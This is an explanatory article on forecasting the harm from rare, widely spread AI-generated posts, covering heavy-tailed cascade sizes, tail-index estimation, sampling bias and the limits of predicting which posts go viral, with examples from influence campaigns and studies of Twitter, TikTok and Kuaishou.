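# Forecasting the tail risk of AI-generated content when cascade sizes are heavy-tailed

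## What does it mean to forecast the tail risk of AI-generated content?

Forecasting the tail risk of AI-generated content means estimating how much harm to expect from the rare posts that reach a very large audience, when most posts reach almost nobody. It combines two older subjects, the study of how posts spread on social media and the statistics of extreme events such as floods, pandemics and insurance losses. Generative AI has made the question more pressing because anyone with a text-to-video tool can now produce posts at very little cost.

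Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned influence campaign, shows the pattern on a small scale. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism and disinformation, reviewed 135 items the campaign posted on X between January and March 2025. Many were videos in which an AI-generated voice imitated a real journalist, professor or police officer. According to ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025), almost all of them drew little attention from real users. One video, which falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. Joseph Bodnar of ISD (2025) told The Washington Post that for this kind of operator, one video in 100 gaining traction counts as a win. The campaign has not reliably achieved even that rate. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*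 (2025) reports no notable engagement from real users in the following quarter, when X removed 73 percent of the sampled posts. In September 2026, ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) counted 269 posts in 21 days aimed at German elections, again with little direct reach unless media or other actors amplified them.

Commercial producers work the same way, with more success. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) describes Chinese makers of "slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content. A typical creator can make more than 50 videos a week and quickly drops formats that fail. Successful clips can pass 100,000 views. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares mass posting to guessing a password by trying every combination, and reports that one AI-generated reel reached 362 million views. On YouTube, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt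 war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) traced 26 channels with a total of 1.8 billion lifetime views. One channel had more than a billion of these, and views of individual videos ranged from single digits to millions. Views vary widely even in streams that fail overall. OpenAI (2025) described an influence operation whose AI newsreader appeared in 56 TikTok videos, which had between 87 and 63,300 views each.

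### Cascades, reach and heavy tails

A *cascade* is one post together with all the resharing that descends from it. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, used nearly the same unit for about a billion events on Twitter, grouping each independent introduction of an item with every later repost of it. Two people who upload the same clip separately therefore start two cascades. AI content often comes in copies. DFRLab found near-identical videos on different channels, and Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) collected a set of AI clips in which a robot in a hospital gown flees the police, including a TikTok compilation that reused a clip from X. Anyone who wants the total audience of a false claim has to add such cascades together.

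*Cascade size* is how far a cascade spread, measured in reshares, likes or views, and these counts can differ greatly for the same post. *Reach* is the number of people or views a post gets, whether friends reshared it or a recommendation system showed it to strangers. A post on TikTok or YouTube can have very large reach with hardly any reshares. View counts are also an imperfect measure of human attention. For example, ISD found TikTok accounts in Operation Overload with more likes than views, a common sign of artificial engagement.

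A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large values are rare but far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Formally, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function (IEEE, *Heavily-tailed distribution*). As a result, the largest value in a sample is often comparable to the sum of all the others.

### The survival function and the tail index

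The *survival function* gives, for any size x, the probability that a post ends up larger than x, written P(size above x). If 2 percent of posts pass 1,000 views, the survival function at 1,000 views is 0.02. For many heavy-tailed quantities it follows, at least among the large values, a *power law*:

P(size above x) = (x/m)^(−α), for x above some minimum m.

The exponent α is the *tail index*. Each time the size grows tenfold, the share of posts that get that far shrinks by a factor of 10^α. With α = 3 that factor is 1,000, with α = 1.4 it is about 25 and with α = 0.9 about 8. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. (Readers who turn to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* will find α used for the exponent of the density, which is one higher, so that a 2.4 there is a tail index of 1.4.)

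Suppose every post gets at least 10 views and the power law holds from there up. For α above 1, the true average is 10 × α/(α − 1) views. The largest of n posts should get roughly 10 × n^(1/α) views, the size that one of the n posts is expected to exceed. The table gives both values, along with the average of the posts below that size.

| Tail index α | True average (views) | Size that one post in 1,000 should pass | Average of the posts below it | Size that one post in a million should pass | Average of the posts below it |
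|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 100 | 14.9 | 1,000 | 15.0 |
| 1.4 | 35 | 1,390 | 30 | 193,000 | 34 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 21,500 | 104 | 46 million | 328 |

With α = 3, a thousand posts are enough to estimate the average views per post, and the largest of a million posts holds less than a ten-thousandth of their total views. With α = 1.4, the average is still finite, but a sample of a thousand posts without an unusual hit puts it about 14 percent too low. With α = 0.9, the average is not finite. The sample average keeps climbing as the sample grows, because each larger sample includes a post big enough to raise it, and the largest of a million posts would hold about an eighth of all the views.

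In general, the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. No real post can have infinite reach, though. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) deals with quantities like this, which have a ceiling but produce data that look as if they had none. In the α = 0.9 example, a ceiling of 8 billion views per post would make the average finite, at between 600 and 700 views, but we could still learn little about that average from a thousand posts.

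### The risk as a chain

The expected harm from a stream of posts is a product of four links:

expected harm = number of posts × chance that a post is harmful × average reach × harm per exposure.

Nobody knows well how many AI-generated posts there are, but better records would settle the number. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialized services generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, but many of those videos never leave the user's account. Its direct count of public posts comes from a crawl of the feed of Sora, OpenAI's video service, which recorded 3.3 million videos in 54 days.

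Reviewers can estimate the chance that a post is harmful by labeling a random sample. Multiplying that chance by the number of posts gives the expected number of harmful posts. When that number is large and the posts are independent, the actual number is usually within a small percentage of it.

Reach is the heavy-tailed factor in the formula. The formula uses its average, which is hard to estimate when α is small. This should be the average for harmful posts, because if they spread further than harmless ones, the average over all posts is too low. *Harm per exposure* is the average damage done when one more person sees a post. It also averages over a distribution, since the damage differs between a comic robot and a fraudulent investment pitch, and from one viewer to the next.

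A small error in α can change the forecast much more than a similar error in the other inputs, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 percent of a year's billion posts are harmful and that reach follows the power law above with α = 1.4. The 10 million harmful posts then collect about 350 million views. If one view in 100,000 leads to a victim, there are 3,500 victims that year. A 10 percent error in the number of posts, the harmful share or the harm per exposure changes that total by 10 percent. Lowering α from 1.4 to 1.2 raises it by about 70 percent, to 6,000, and a modest data set might be too small to distinguish the two values.

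### Three forecasting questions

People who ask for a forecast of viral AI content may want to know which post will spread, how many posts will pass a given size in a year, or how much total harm will follow. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Predicting which post will spread is a forecast about individual posts. Martin, Hofman and colleagues observed in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* that the question of which post will spread remained unanswered partly because nobody had specified it adequately, for instance by stating what information the forecaster may use and when. A poor record of predicting individual posts does not rule out the other forecasts, just as a fire insurer can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn next year.

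The expected number of posts above a given size is the total number of posts times the survival function at that size. In the invented example, 10 million harmful posts should yield one post a year above a million views if α = 1.4, and ten if α = 1.2. If posts behave independently, a forecast of one a year also leaves a 37 percent chance of a year with none, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the danger has gone. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, point out that a forecaster can sometimes estimate the survival function well even when the mean can't be estimated. This works only for sizes the data already contain. Beyond the largest observation, the forecaster has to extrapolate using the tail index, which is why the count in the example is so sensitive to it.

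Total harm depends on how far large posts go past a threshold. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compared the expected loss above a threshold K with the probability of passing K multiplied by the loss at K. Under a thin tail, the two agree once K is large. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the first is larger by a factor of α/(α − 1). With α = 1.4, posts that pass a million views average 3.5 million, and those that pass 10 million average 35 million, so there is no typical "viral post" on which to base a budget. With α = 1.1, the factor is 11. A forecaster could be right every year about whether some fake video will pass a million views and still be wrong about the damage by a factor of ten.

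Taleb and colleagues go further and call survival functions essentially useless for risk management, since insurers hedge with the *expected shortfall*, the average size of the events that exceed a threshold. That seems too strong for online content, because a platform deciding how many reviewers to keep on call for fast-rising posts needs a count of those posts. They are right about total harm, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that the expected shortfall may be infinite when the mean of the losses is infinite.

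A heavy tail does not by itself prove that a few giant posts do most of the harm, because they may account for only a small share of total views. In the power-law example, posts with more than a million views receive a share (1,000,000/10)^(1 − α) of all views. With α = 1.4 that share is 1 percent, so nearly all the exposure comes from smaller posts. With α = 1.1 it is 32 percent, from about three posts in every million.

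### Why the sample average misleads

The mean of a small sample of posts can describe ordinary posts accurately but underestimate the average reach of the whole stream, sometimes by a wide margin, because the sample misses the rare posts that spread widely. Goel and colleagues found that "viral hits" occur at a rate of about one in a million, and estimated that finding a few hundred of them requires an initial sample of around a billion events. A sample of a thousand posts will almost certainly contain none. With a tail exponent of α = 1.1 and a minimum of 10 views, the true average is 110 views, but a thousand posts with none above the expected maximum average about 51.

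Operation Overload shows how unstable the result can be. Its one successful video adds about 31,000 views per item to the average for the first quarter of 2025. An analyst who began work in April would have seen no such video and might have estimated the campaign's average reach among real users at close to zero.

When tails are this heavy, more data improves the sample mean only slowly. Taleb and colleagues calculate that with α of about 1.13, a sample mean needs 10^14 observations to become as reliable as the mean of 30 observations from a normal distribution. That is more than ten thousand times the number of AI videos in the 2026 estimate. In his section on fat tails in *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo repeats Taleb's rule of thumb that anything with α of 2.5 or less should be treated as unpredictable in practice. The rule concerns averages and doesn't rule out estimating the tail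 index itself.

Instead of using the sample mean, an analyst can use what *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls "plug-in" estimation. The analyst first estimates the shape of the tail from the large values, usually by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution above a high threshold, and then computes the mean that this shape implies. This "shadow mean" accounts for possible extreme events missing from the sample. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the method to war casualties and found a shadow mean almost three times the sample mean at the lowest thresholds.

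The accuracy of the shadow mean depends on the assumed tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that the common method of fitting a straight line by least squares can give substantially wrong exponents. Some data sets previously described as power laws failed their tests. A shadow mean for AI-generated posts therefore has to be based on measured cascade sizes, including enough large ones to show the shape of the tail.

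## How unequal are cascade sizes, and why?

Most links that people posted on Twitter in 2011 and 2012 drew no reposts. Goel and colleagues gathered tweets from that period that linked to a set of popular news, video, image and petition sites, and rebuilt the cascade behind each link. A user who posted a link started a new cascade if no account they followed had posted it before. If several had, the researchers treated the account that the tweet credited as the source or, if it credited none of them, the one that had posted most recently. They estimate that this rule finds the right source about 95 percent of the time. The average cascade held 1.3 posts, so ten original posts led to about three reposts. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

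These two rates give a first estimate of α. The share of cascades that reach 1,000 posts is 100,000/4,000 = 25 times smaller than the share that reach 100. Under a power law this factor is 10^α, so α = log₁₀ 25 ≈ 1.4. *Why Do Cascade Sizes Follow a Power-Law?* (Węgrzycki, Pacuk and colleagues, 2017) reports a density exponent of 2.3 for a separate sample of retweets from May 2013. The tail index is one less than the density exponent, so it is 1.3, close to the estimate here.

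The value of 1.4 applies only to large cascades. If the same law held down to a single post, about one cascade in 630 would reach 100 posts, more than six times the measured rate, and the average cascade would hold more than three posts. With this slope, a one-in-a-million cascade would have about 5,200 posts. If the slope holds for all cascades above 100 posts, they average about 350 posts and contain roughly 7 percent of all posts in the data, so most sharing on Twitter took place in tiny cascades.

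The large cascades were mostly broadcasts. Goel and colleagues measured a cascade's shape by its *structural virality*, the average number of reposting steps between any two of its posts. This average is about 2 when everyone reposts directly from one account, and long chains of person-to-person sharing push it higher. For images and videos, the median structural virality stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 posts or more. Petitions, which few celebrities promote, had a median of 7 to 8. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Cascades of similar size took very different shapes, from pure broadcasts to deep branching trees, but on average a cascade became large because an account with a large audience posted the content. Operation Overload's one successful video followed this pattern.

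### Views on recommendation feeds

On short-video apps, an algorithm chooses most of what people watch, and views matter more than reposts. In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied Kuaishou, a Chinese app where 90 percent of the videos people watch come from recommendations. They counted the views that 248 million videos, uploaded between July 29 and August 12, 2024, each received in their first seven days. For comparison, they did the same with 4.7 million videos on Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos where users usually click on what they want to see. They left out videos that nobody watched.

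Views on Kuaishou were extremely unequal. The top 0.1 percent of videos received 58.8 percent of all views, while the least-watched 80 percent received 1.6 percent. About 36 percent of the videos had ten views or fewer, and about 7,000 passed 5 million. On Bilibili, the top 0.1 percent of videos received 28.9 percent of views, and only 38 videos passed 5 million.

Such shares can be turned into values of α. If one power law holds for all videos, the size that a fraction p of them exceeds is m × p^(−1/α), where m is the minimum. Putting this into the earlier formula for the share of views above a given size shows that the top fraction p receives a share

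share = p^(1 − 1/α).

For Kuaishou's top 0.1 percent, solving 0.588 = 0.001^(1 − 1/α) gives α = 1.08. The same calculation for the top 0.01 percent gives α = 1.19.

| | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views, top 0.1% of videos | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| α from that share | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| Share of views, top 0.01% of videos | 22.7% | 6.8% |
| α from that share | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| α within the top 0.1% alone | 1.7 | 2.7 |

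No single α fits both shares. With α = 1.08, the top 0.01 percent of Kuaishou videos would get 49 percent of all views, more than twice the share Chen and colleagues measured.

Part of the mismatch could come from the bottom of the distribution, where we have no reason to expect a power law. To rule this out, we can look only at the top 0.1 percent of videos. The most-watched tenth of that group took 22.7/58.8 = 39 percent of its views, and setting 0.39 = 0.1^(1 − 1/α) gives α = 1.7. A similar calculation inside the top 20 percent gives only α = 1.11. The tail therefore gets thinner toward its end, and the thinning is stronger on Bilibili.

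Forecasts of rare events are sensitive to α. If a giant Kuaishou video is one with more than 100 times the views needed to reach the top 0.1 percent, an α of 1.08 implies about 17 times as many giant videos as an α of 1.7. An analyst who infers α from a headline figure such as "the top 0.1 percent take 59 percent of views" would get about 1.08 and expect far too many giant videos.

In *SILC*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fitted a Pareto distribution, the standard form of a power law, to the play counts of 2.65 million TikTok videos from the feeds of 100 users who donated their data. The fit has α = 1.62 and a minimum of 1. They also report that about 20 percent of the videos account for 80 percent of the views, which would require an α of 1.16. With α = 1.62, the top 20 percent would take only 54 percent. The fitted distribution would also have an average of 2.6 views, far below any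 plausible average for TikTok. A rough picture of inequality was enough for their purpose, which was to design a better cache for video delivery, but their α is a poor basis for extrapolating to rare sizes.

*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of ordinary TikTok posts. TikTok gives each post an ID number built from the time of posting and a few machine codes. The researchers worked out the pattern, tried every plausible number for one hour of April 10, 2024, and obtained more than 99 percent of the posts still available from that hour, about 5.16 million. Posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common count was around 100. Five accounts with default usernames each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times in the hour, and their posts averaged 1.9 views.

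A power law also can't describe the full distribution of TikTok view counts, because that distribution peaks at around 100 views, while a power law's density is highest at its minimum and falls from there.

### Telling a power law from a lognormal

The main alternative to the power law is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent random factors multiply, as they might when each round of recommendation multiplies a video's audience by an unpredictable amount. A lognormal can be very unequal, but its mean and variance are always finite. On logarithmic axes, a power law's survival function is a straight line, while a lognormal's bends steadily downward. When the bell curve is wide, the bend is so gentle that the two look alike over a tenfold or hundredfold range of sizes.

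Both kinds of curve can pass exactly through the two rates from Twitter, but they give different forecasts for sizes beyond the data. The table extends both curves to those sizes.

| Cascade size (posts) | Power law, α = 1.4 | Lognormal through the same two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
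| 100,000 | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 370 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 55 billion |

At 10,000 posts the two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, which would be hard to notice even in a large data set. At a million posts they differ by a factor of about 35.

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding between such candidates. The analyst first picks a lower cut-off x_min and estimates the tail index from the n observations above it by maximum likelihood:

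α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min).

The analyst repeats this for many cut-offs and keeps the one whose fitted curve lies closest to the data, as measured by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions. The analyst then checks whether a power law is plausible by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted law, refitting each one, and counting how often the gap is at least as large as it was for the real data. If this almost never happens, the power law is a bad description of the data.

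The last step uses a likelihood ratio to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. For each observation above the cut-off, the analyst divides its probability under the power law by its probability under the lognormal and takes the logarithm, then sums these logarithms. A clearly positive total favors the power law, a clearly negative one favors the lognormal, and one close to zero relative to its random variation is inconclusive.

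Studies often leave open whether cascade sizes follow a power law. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) fitted one to cascades on MoltBook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Above a cut-off of 104, the density exponent was 2.57, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.57. The power law fit much better than an exponential distribution but only marginally better than a lognormal (p = 0.03). The comparison with a truncated power law, which follows a power law and then falls off faster, was inconclusive. According to *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007), lognormals and stretched exponentials can both look like power laws over part of their range, and there is no "silver bullet" for telling them apart.

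The Kuaishou shares also support the caution in these papers. The tail index rises from 1.1 to 1.7 toward the top, as we would expect from a lognormal or a truncated power law, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on YouTube had already found power laws with truncated tails. For AI-generated content, it is safest to fit both kinds of curve and report the range between them. If the two agree on the number of posts above a given size, the choice of curve doesn't matter there. Where they disagree by a factor of 35, a single number would hide the fact that the forecaster doesn't know the rate.

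### How data collection changes the tail

All of this assumes that the sample represents the platform, which few samples do. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) ran the same TikTok searches through three tools in August 2025. For hashtag and keyword searches, they could compare the official Research API with Apify, a commercial scraping service. The results had no videos in common. The Research API returned hundreds of thousands of videos, most with low engagement. Apify returned about 13,000, with much higher numbers of views, likes, shares and comments.

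The difference probably comes from how the tools collect videos. Apify loads the hashtag and search pages that TikTok shows to its users, so it collects what TikTok chooses to display. In its default mode, the Research API works backward from the newest video, and one search for the very common term "fyp" covered only six minutes of uploads. Some of those videos may have been too new to have many views. Jeon and colleagues do not conclude that either tool is the biased one, since they had no complete record of TikTok to compare with. This is a problem for forecasting because the tools differ most on large posts.

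If a tool returns each post with probability proportional to its views, as a feed roughly does, large posts are overrepresented and the tail index α in the sample is exactly 1 lower than the true one. A platform with a true α of 1.7 would appear to have an α of 0.7, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. The donated TikTok feeds have this problem because a video enters the sample only if TikTok recommended it to one of the 100 users, which is much more likely for popular videos. This is another reason not to treat the 1.62 estimated from those feeds as the tail index of all TikTok posts.

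Even for the near-complete hour, Steel and colleagues retrieved fewer than half of the roughly 12 million posts they estimate people created. Across their two samples, about 23 percent of posts had been deleted and another 23 percent were private. Collection began two months after the posts went up and took five months. If users or moderators take down harmful posts more often than harmless ones, any sample gathered later will contain too few harmful posts, and the missing ones may include some of the largest. A study of harmful AI-generated content would need to record posts soon after they appear and then follow their view counts.

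Samples of cascades can be skewed too. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) uses two data sets that leave out every post without a retweet, and one of them was also more likely to include links with large cascades. The average cascade size in either data set would be well above the 1.3 that Goel and colleagues found.

### Why simple word of mouth cannot produce the tail

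Large cascades may be due to chance, with all posts alike and a few getting lucky. The standard way to test this is a *branching process*, in which each person who posts an item recruits a random number of further posters, who do the same. If the average number of recruits is r, the average cascade has 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) posts. With a mean size of 1.3, r = 1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23.

Now suppose that each poster has many followers, who decide independently and with the same small probability whether to repost. The number of recruits then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a cascade ends with exactly n posts is

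P(n) = e^(−rn) (rn)^(n−1) / n!

For large n, each additional post multiplies the probability that a cascade reaches n posts by about r × e^(1 − r), which is 0.5 when r = 0.23. The exact formula gives a chance below one in 10^32 of reaching 100 posts. On Twitter, one cascade in 4,000 reached that size, so luck alone, among identical posts and similar users, cannot explain the tail.

Raising r does not solve the problem. At the *critical* value, r = 1, each poster prompts one more person to post on average. The process then produces a power law, but with α = 0.5, a much heavier tail than the measured 1.4. Just below 1, cascades follow the same power law up to some size and then fall off exponentially. The average cascade would also be far larger than 1.3 posts.

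Gleeson and colleagues found that the branching idea is consistent with real data. They examined 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010. The average number of recruits per retweeter stayed about the same from one generation to the next, at 0.46 in the referendum data and 0.90 in the link data. Both are below the critical value, so the cascades were dying out as they spread. (These values are higher than 0.23 at least partly because the data omit posts without retweets.) The distribution of recruits also stayed roughly the same across generations, so there was no need to assume that an item loses its novelty as it spreads.

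We can't assume that everyone's number of recruits comes from the same narrow distribution. In Gleeson and colleagues' model, a retweeter with k followers recruits a binomial number of them, and k varies enormously between accounts. They also found that a limited-attention model fits better than one in which every follower is equally likely to retweet. In the limited-attention model, a user's chance of retweeting a given tweet is inversely proportional to the number of accounts the user follows, because more tweets compete for the same attention.

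### Hubs, appeal and recommendation

Cascade sizes could be unequal because posts differ in appeal, accounts differ in audience, or a recommendation system gives some posts far more exposure than others. Goel and colleagues tested the effects of appeal and audience in simulations on a network of 25 million users, with about a billion cascades for each setting.

When all posts had the same appeal and all users had similar numbers of followers, cascade sizes clustered tightly around the average, much as the calculation above suggests. Goel and colleagues then varied appeal between posts according to a power law while keeping follower counts similar, which produced a heavy tail. But without large accounts, a cascade could grow large only through many generations of sharing, so size and structural virality rose together, unlike on Twitter.

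The best match came from a model in which all posts had the same appeal but follower counts followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.3, from 10 followers up to a million. With r at about 0.5, this model reproduced the typical structural virality and its weak link to size. It also nearly matched the target share of cascades that reach 100 posts, although that target was a rounded "one in one thousand" and the measured rate was one in 4,000. It did not reproduce how much cascades of equal size differ in shape. Letting appeal vary on this network did not help and brought back the strong link between size and structural virality.

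Follower counts have a density exponent of 2.3, which means a tail index of 1.3. If every follower reposts with the same probability, and accounts of all sizes post equally often, the number of direct reposts also has a tail index of 1.3, close to the 1.4 measured for cascades. Under these assumptions, the heavy tail of cascade sizes on Twitter comes mostly from the heavy tail of follower counts.

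Two other groups found that a constant reposting probability gives too many large cascades. Węgrzycki and colleagues ran the simplest spreading model on Twitter's follower network. The simulated cascades were either smaller than 100 or extremely large, whereas real cascades also fall in between. They cite an earlier estimate that cascades above 2,500 made up 1.34 percent of simulated cascades, about 170 times their 0.008 percent share of real ones. Their own alternative, in which information flows only from more popular to less popular users, provably gives a power law, but its density exponent is 1, far from the 2.3 in their data.

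In *Realistic modelling of information spread using peer-to-peer diffusion patterns*, Zhou, Pei and colleagues (2020) found that on LiveJournal, Weibo and Twitter, each follower of a large account is less likely to repost than each follower of a small one. They suggest that followers may see a celebrity's posts as old news, or may follow so many busy accounts that they overlook most posts. Simulations with a constant repost probability produced cascades substantially larger than the real ones on all three platforms. Simulations in which the probability depended on both users' numbers of connections came much closer to the real sizes.

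The effect on the tail is moderate on Weibo and Twitter. The reposting probability fell in proportion to the follower count raised to the power −0.05 on one and −0.25 on the other, so an account with 100 times as many followers still gets between 32 and 79 times as many direct reposts. A tail index of 1.3 for followers then becomes 1.4 to 1.7 for reposts. The Twitter sample in this study covers only tweets about the discovery of the Higgs boson. On LiveJournal, a blogging community with mutual friendships, the probability fell so steeply (exponent −1.22) that a larger audience brought no more reposts. Whether accounts with many followers produce a heavy tail therefore depends on how the platform works.

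None of these models includes a recommendation system, which is the main route to a large audience on TikTok or Kuaishou. In the TikTok hour, the average post had 14 shares and 2,533 views, or about one share for every 180 views, so sharing can account for only part of that reach. An algorithm can give a post from an unknown account as large an audience as a celebrity's, and Chen and colleagues found signs of this. On Kuaishou, creators whose videos usually did poorly had a better chance of a hit (a video in the top 5 percent by views) than similar creators on Bilibili, and a creator's videos varied more in rank. They suggest that a recommendation system can estimate interest more accurately once a video has had many interactions, so popular videos gain further exposure.

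If so, differences in appeal may matter more on recommendation feeds than they did on Twitter in 2012, because the algorithm amplifies them directly. This change is important for makers of AI-generated content because a new account with no followers could hardly start a large cascade under the Twitter model, but on a recommendation feed it has another chance with every upload. How well anyone can predict which upload will succeed is a separate question.

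### The ceiling set by a finite audience

No post can reach more people than there are. Repost cascades on Twitter stayed far below this limit. The largest in the sample of Węgrzycki and colleagues had about 70,000 participants, on a network of roughly 300 million users. View counts on a recommendation feed come much closer to it.

Kuaishou has about 300 million daily users. Among the videos uploaded in two weeks, about 7,000 passed 5 million views in their first seven days. If the tail had continued from there with α = 1.7, about seven of them would have passed 300 million views, one for each daily user. With α = 1.08, about 80 would have. Even seven seems like a lot, because the app selects videos to suit each person's interests and few clips suit everybody. The tail probably starts to fall off faster well before 300 million views, as a video runs out of people who might want to watch it.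 This may explain some of the thinning in the top 0.1 percent.

How much the ceiling affects total exposure depends on α. Under an unlimited power law with α = 1.7, videos with more than 300 million views would hold 6 percent of all views going to videos above 5 million, so cutting off the tail at 300 million changes little. With α = 1.08 they would hold 71 percent, and the forecast would depend mainly on videos larger than the ceiling allows.

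The limit is firm for the number of people reached but looser for views, because one person can watch a clip several times. It also differs between platforms. Masood and colleagues give 1 billion monthly users for TikTok, 1.8 billion for Instagram and 2 billion for YouTube Shorts, and copies of the same clip can run on all three. A forecaster does not need to know the limit precisely. In the earlier example with α = 0.9, cutting the limit by a factor of about 27, from 8 billion views to 300 million, lowers the average only from about 690 views per post to about 470.

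## Can the rare large cascade be picked out in advance?

A forecaster can use the survival function to estimate roughly how many posts will become very large, but not which ones. How well a forecaster can identify them depends on when the forecast is made. An *ex ante prediction* uses only information that exists before a post starts to spread, such as its content, author and time of posting. A *peeking prediction* also uses the first part of the cascade. Martin and colleagues compare peeking to forecasting a film's total revenue after its opening weekend, which often works well but doesn't help someone decide which film to make. Peeking has a further drawback with harmful posts, because some people have already seen the post by the time the forecast is made.

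### Skill and luck

Martin and colleagues divide the causes of a post's success into skill and luck. *Skill* covers every stable property of the post and its author that affects how far the post spreads, including its appeal and the size of the author's audience. *Luck* is the variation that remains among posts with the same skill. If S is cascade size and Q is skill, luck accounts for this share of the variance in size:

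F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S)

F is the average variance in size among posts of equal skill, divided by the variance among all posts. R² = 1 − F is the share of variance that perfect knowledge of skill would remove. It would be 1 if posts of equal skill always reached the same size, and 0 if they differed as much as posts in general. Real forecasters measure skill imperfectly, so their R² should fall below this limit.

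The researchers then tried to get as close to the limit as possible. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, and counted their retweets until the end of March. They trained random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees) on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

Content predicted little of the variation in cascade size. R² stayed below 0.05 even when the model included the site, the topic and the number of retweets that earlier tweets of the same link had received. Basic facts about the author, such as follower count and account age, gave an R² of almost 0.2. Adding the author's past success (the average number of retweets on their last 200 tweets) raised it to 0.42. The best R² was 0.48, on a subset of 183 million tweets with complete information. Past success alone did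 almost as well as all the features together.

The other half of the variance could be luck, or skill that the researchers failed to measure. To separate the two, they simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million accounts, where they could set each post's appeal. They expressed appeal as r, the average number of further reposts each repost prompts. When every post had the same r, between 0.2 and 0.3, a forecaster who knew r and the starting account could reach an R² of up to 0.93. When r averaged 0.2 and varied by 15 percent between posts, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact r. Martin and colleagues think this happens because posts with a higher r produce larger cascades that also vary more in size.

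Errors in measuring appeal also lower the limit on prediction accuracy. In simulations where r was 0.3 for every post, R² was 0.8 when the forecaster's estimate of appeal had an error of 20 percent, and less than 0.6 when the error was 30 percent. Nobody can measure the appeal of a new video to within 20 percent before anyone has watched it, so these results suggest that the R² of 0.48 on real tweets may not be far below what is possible.

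The exact limits are less certain than the direction. The simulations assume that every follower reposts with the same probability, an assumption that produced too many large cascades in the studies by Węgrzycki, Zhou and their colleagues. R² is also unstable for heavy-tailed data. With a tail index below 2, a few of the largest cascades make up much of the sample variance, so the score depends heavily on whether the model anticipated them. A low R² therefore mostly reflects failure on the posts that matter most for tail risk.

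### Right about groups, wrong about single posts

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011), an earlier Twitter study, shows that a forecast can be poor for individuals and still very good on average. The study followed 74 million links that 1.6 million users posted over two months in 2009, and used the first month to predict the average size of each user's cascades in the second. Its method, a regression tree, sorts users into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the same value for everyone in a group. The only useful predictors were the user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before.

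Bakshy and colleagues' predictions had an R² of 0.98 against the actual average for each group, but 0.34 against individual users. Martin and colleagues' 0.48 isn't comparable with the 0.34 they treat as the earlier record, because theirs is for single tweets and the 0.34 is for a user's average over many links. For single posts, Bakshy and colleagues got 0.31, using 795 links that crowd workers had rated for interest and positive feeling. They deliberately included many large cascades in that sample, so the figure doesn't carry over to an ordinary stream of posts.

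Links rated more interesting had larger cascades on average, yet the ratings did not improve the forecast at all. For every interesting link that spread, many equally interesting ones did not. The same was true of links from successful users. Even the most promising users, with more than about 1,870 followers and a strong record, could expect only about 8.7 reposts per link.

A forecast of total risk only needs to be accurate for groups of posts. Suppose the accounts in one group publish 100,000 posts a month, and one post in 1,000 becomes a large cascade. If the posts are independent, a forecaster who knows this rate will expect 100 large cascades and will usually be within 20 of the true number. But if the forecaster has to pick 100 posts that will become large cascades, and has no information that distinguishes the group's posts, there is a 90 percent chance that every pick is wrong.

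Total reposts are harder to forecast than the number of large cascades. With a tail index of 1.4, halving the typical error in a group's average reposts per post takes about 11 times as many posts, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that marketers should pay many ordinary accounts and rely on the average result rather than look for the one account that will start a craze. Mass producers of AI videos follow a similar strategy when they upload dozens of clips a week and keep the formats that work.

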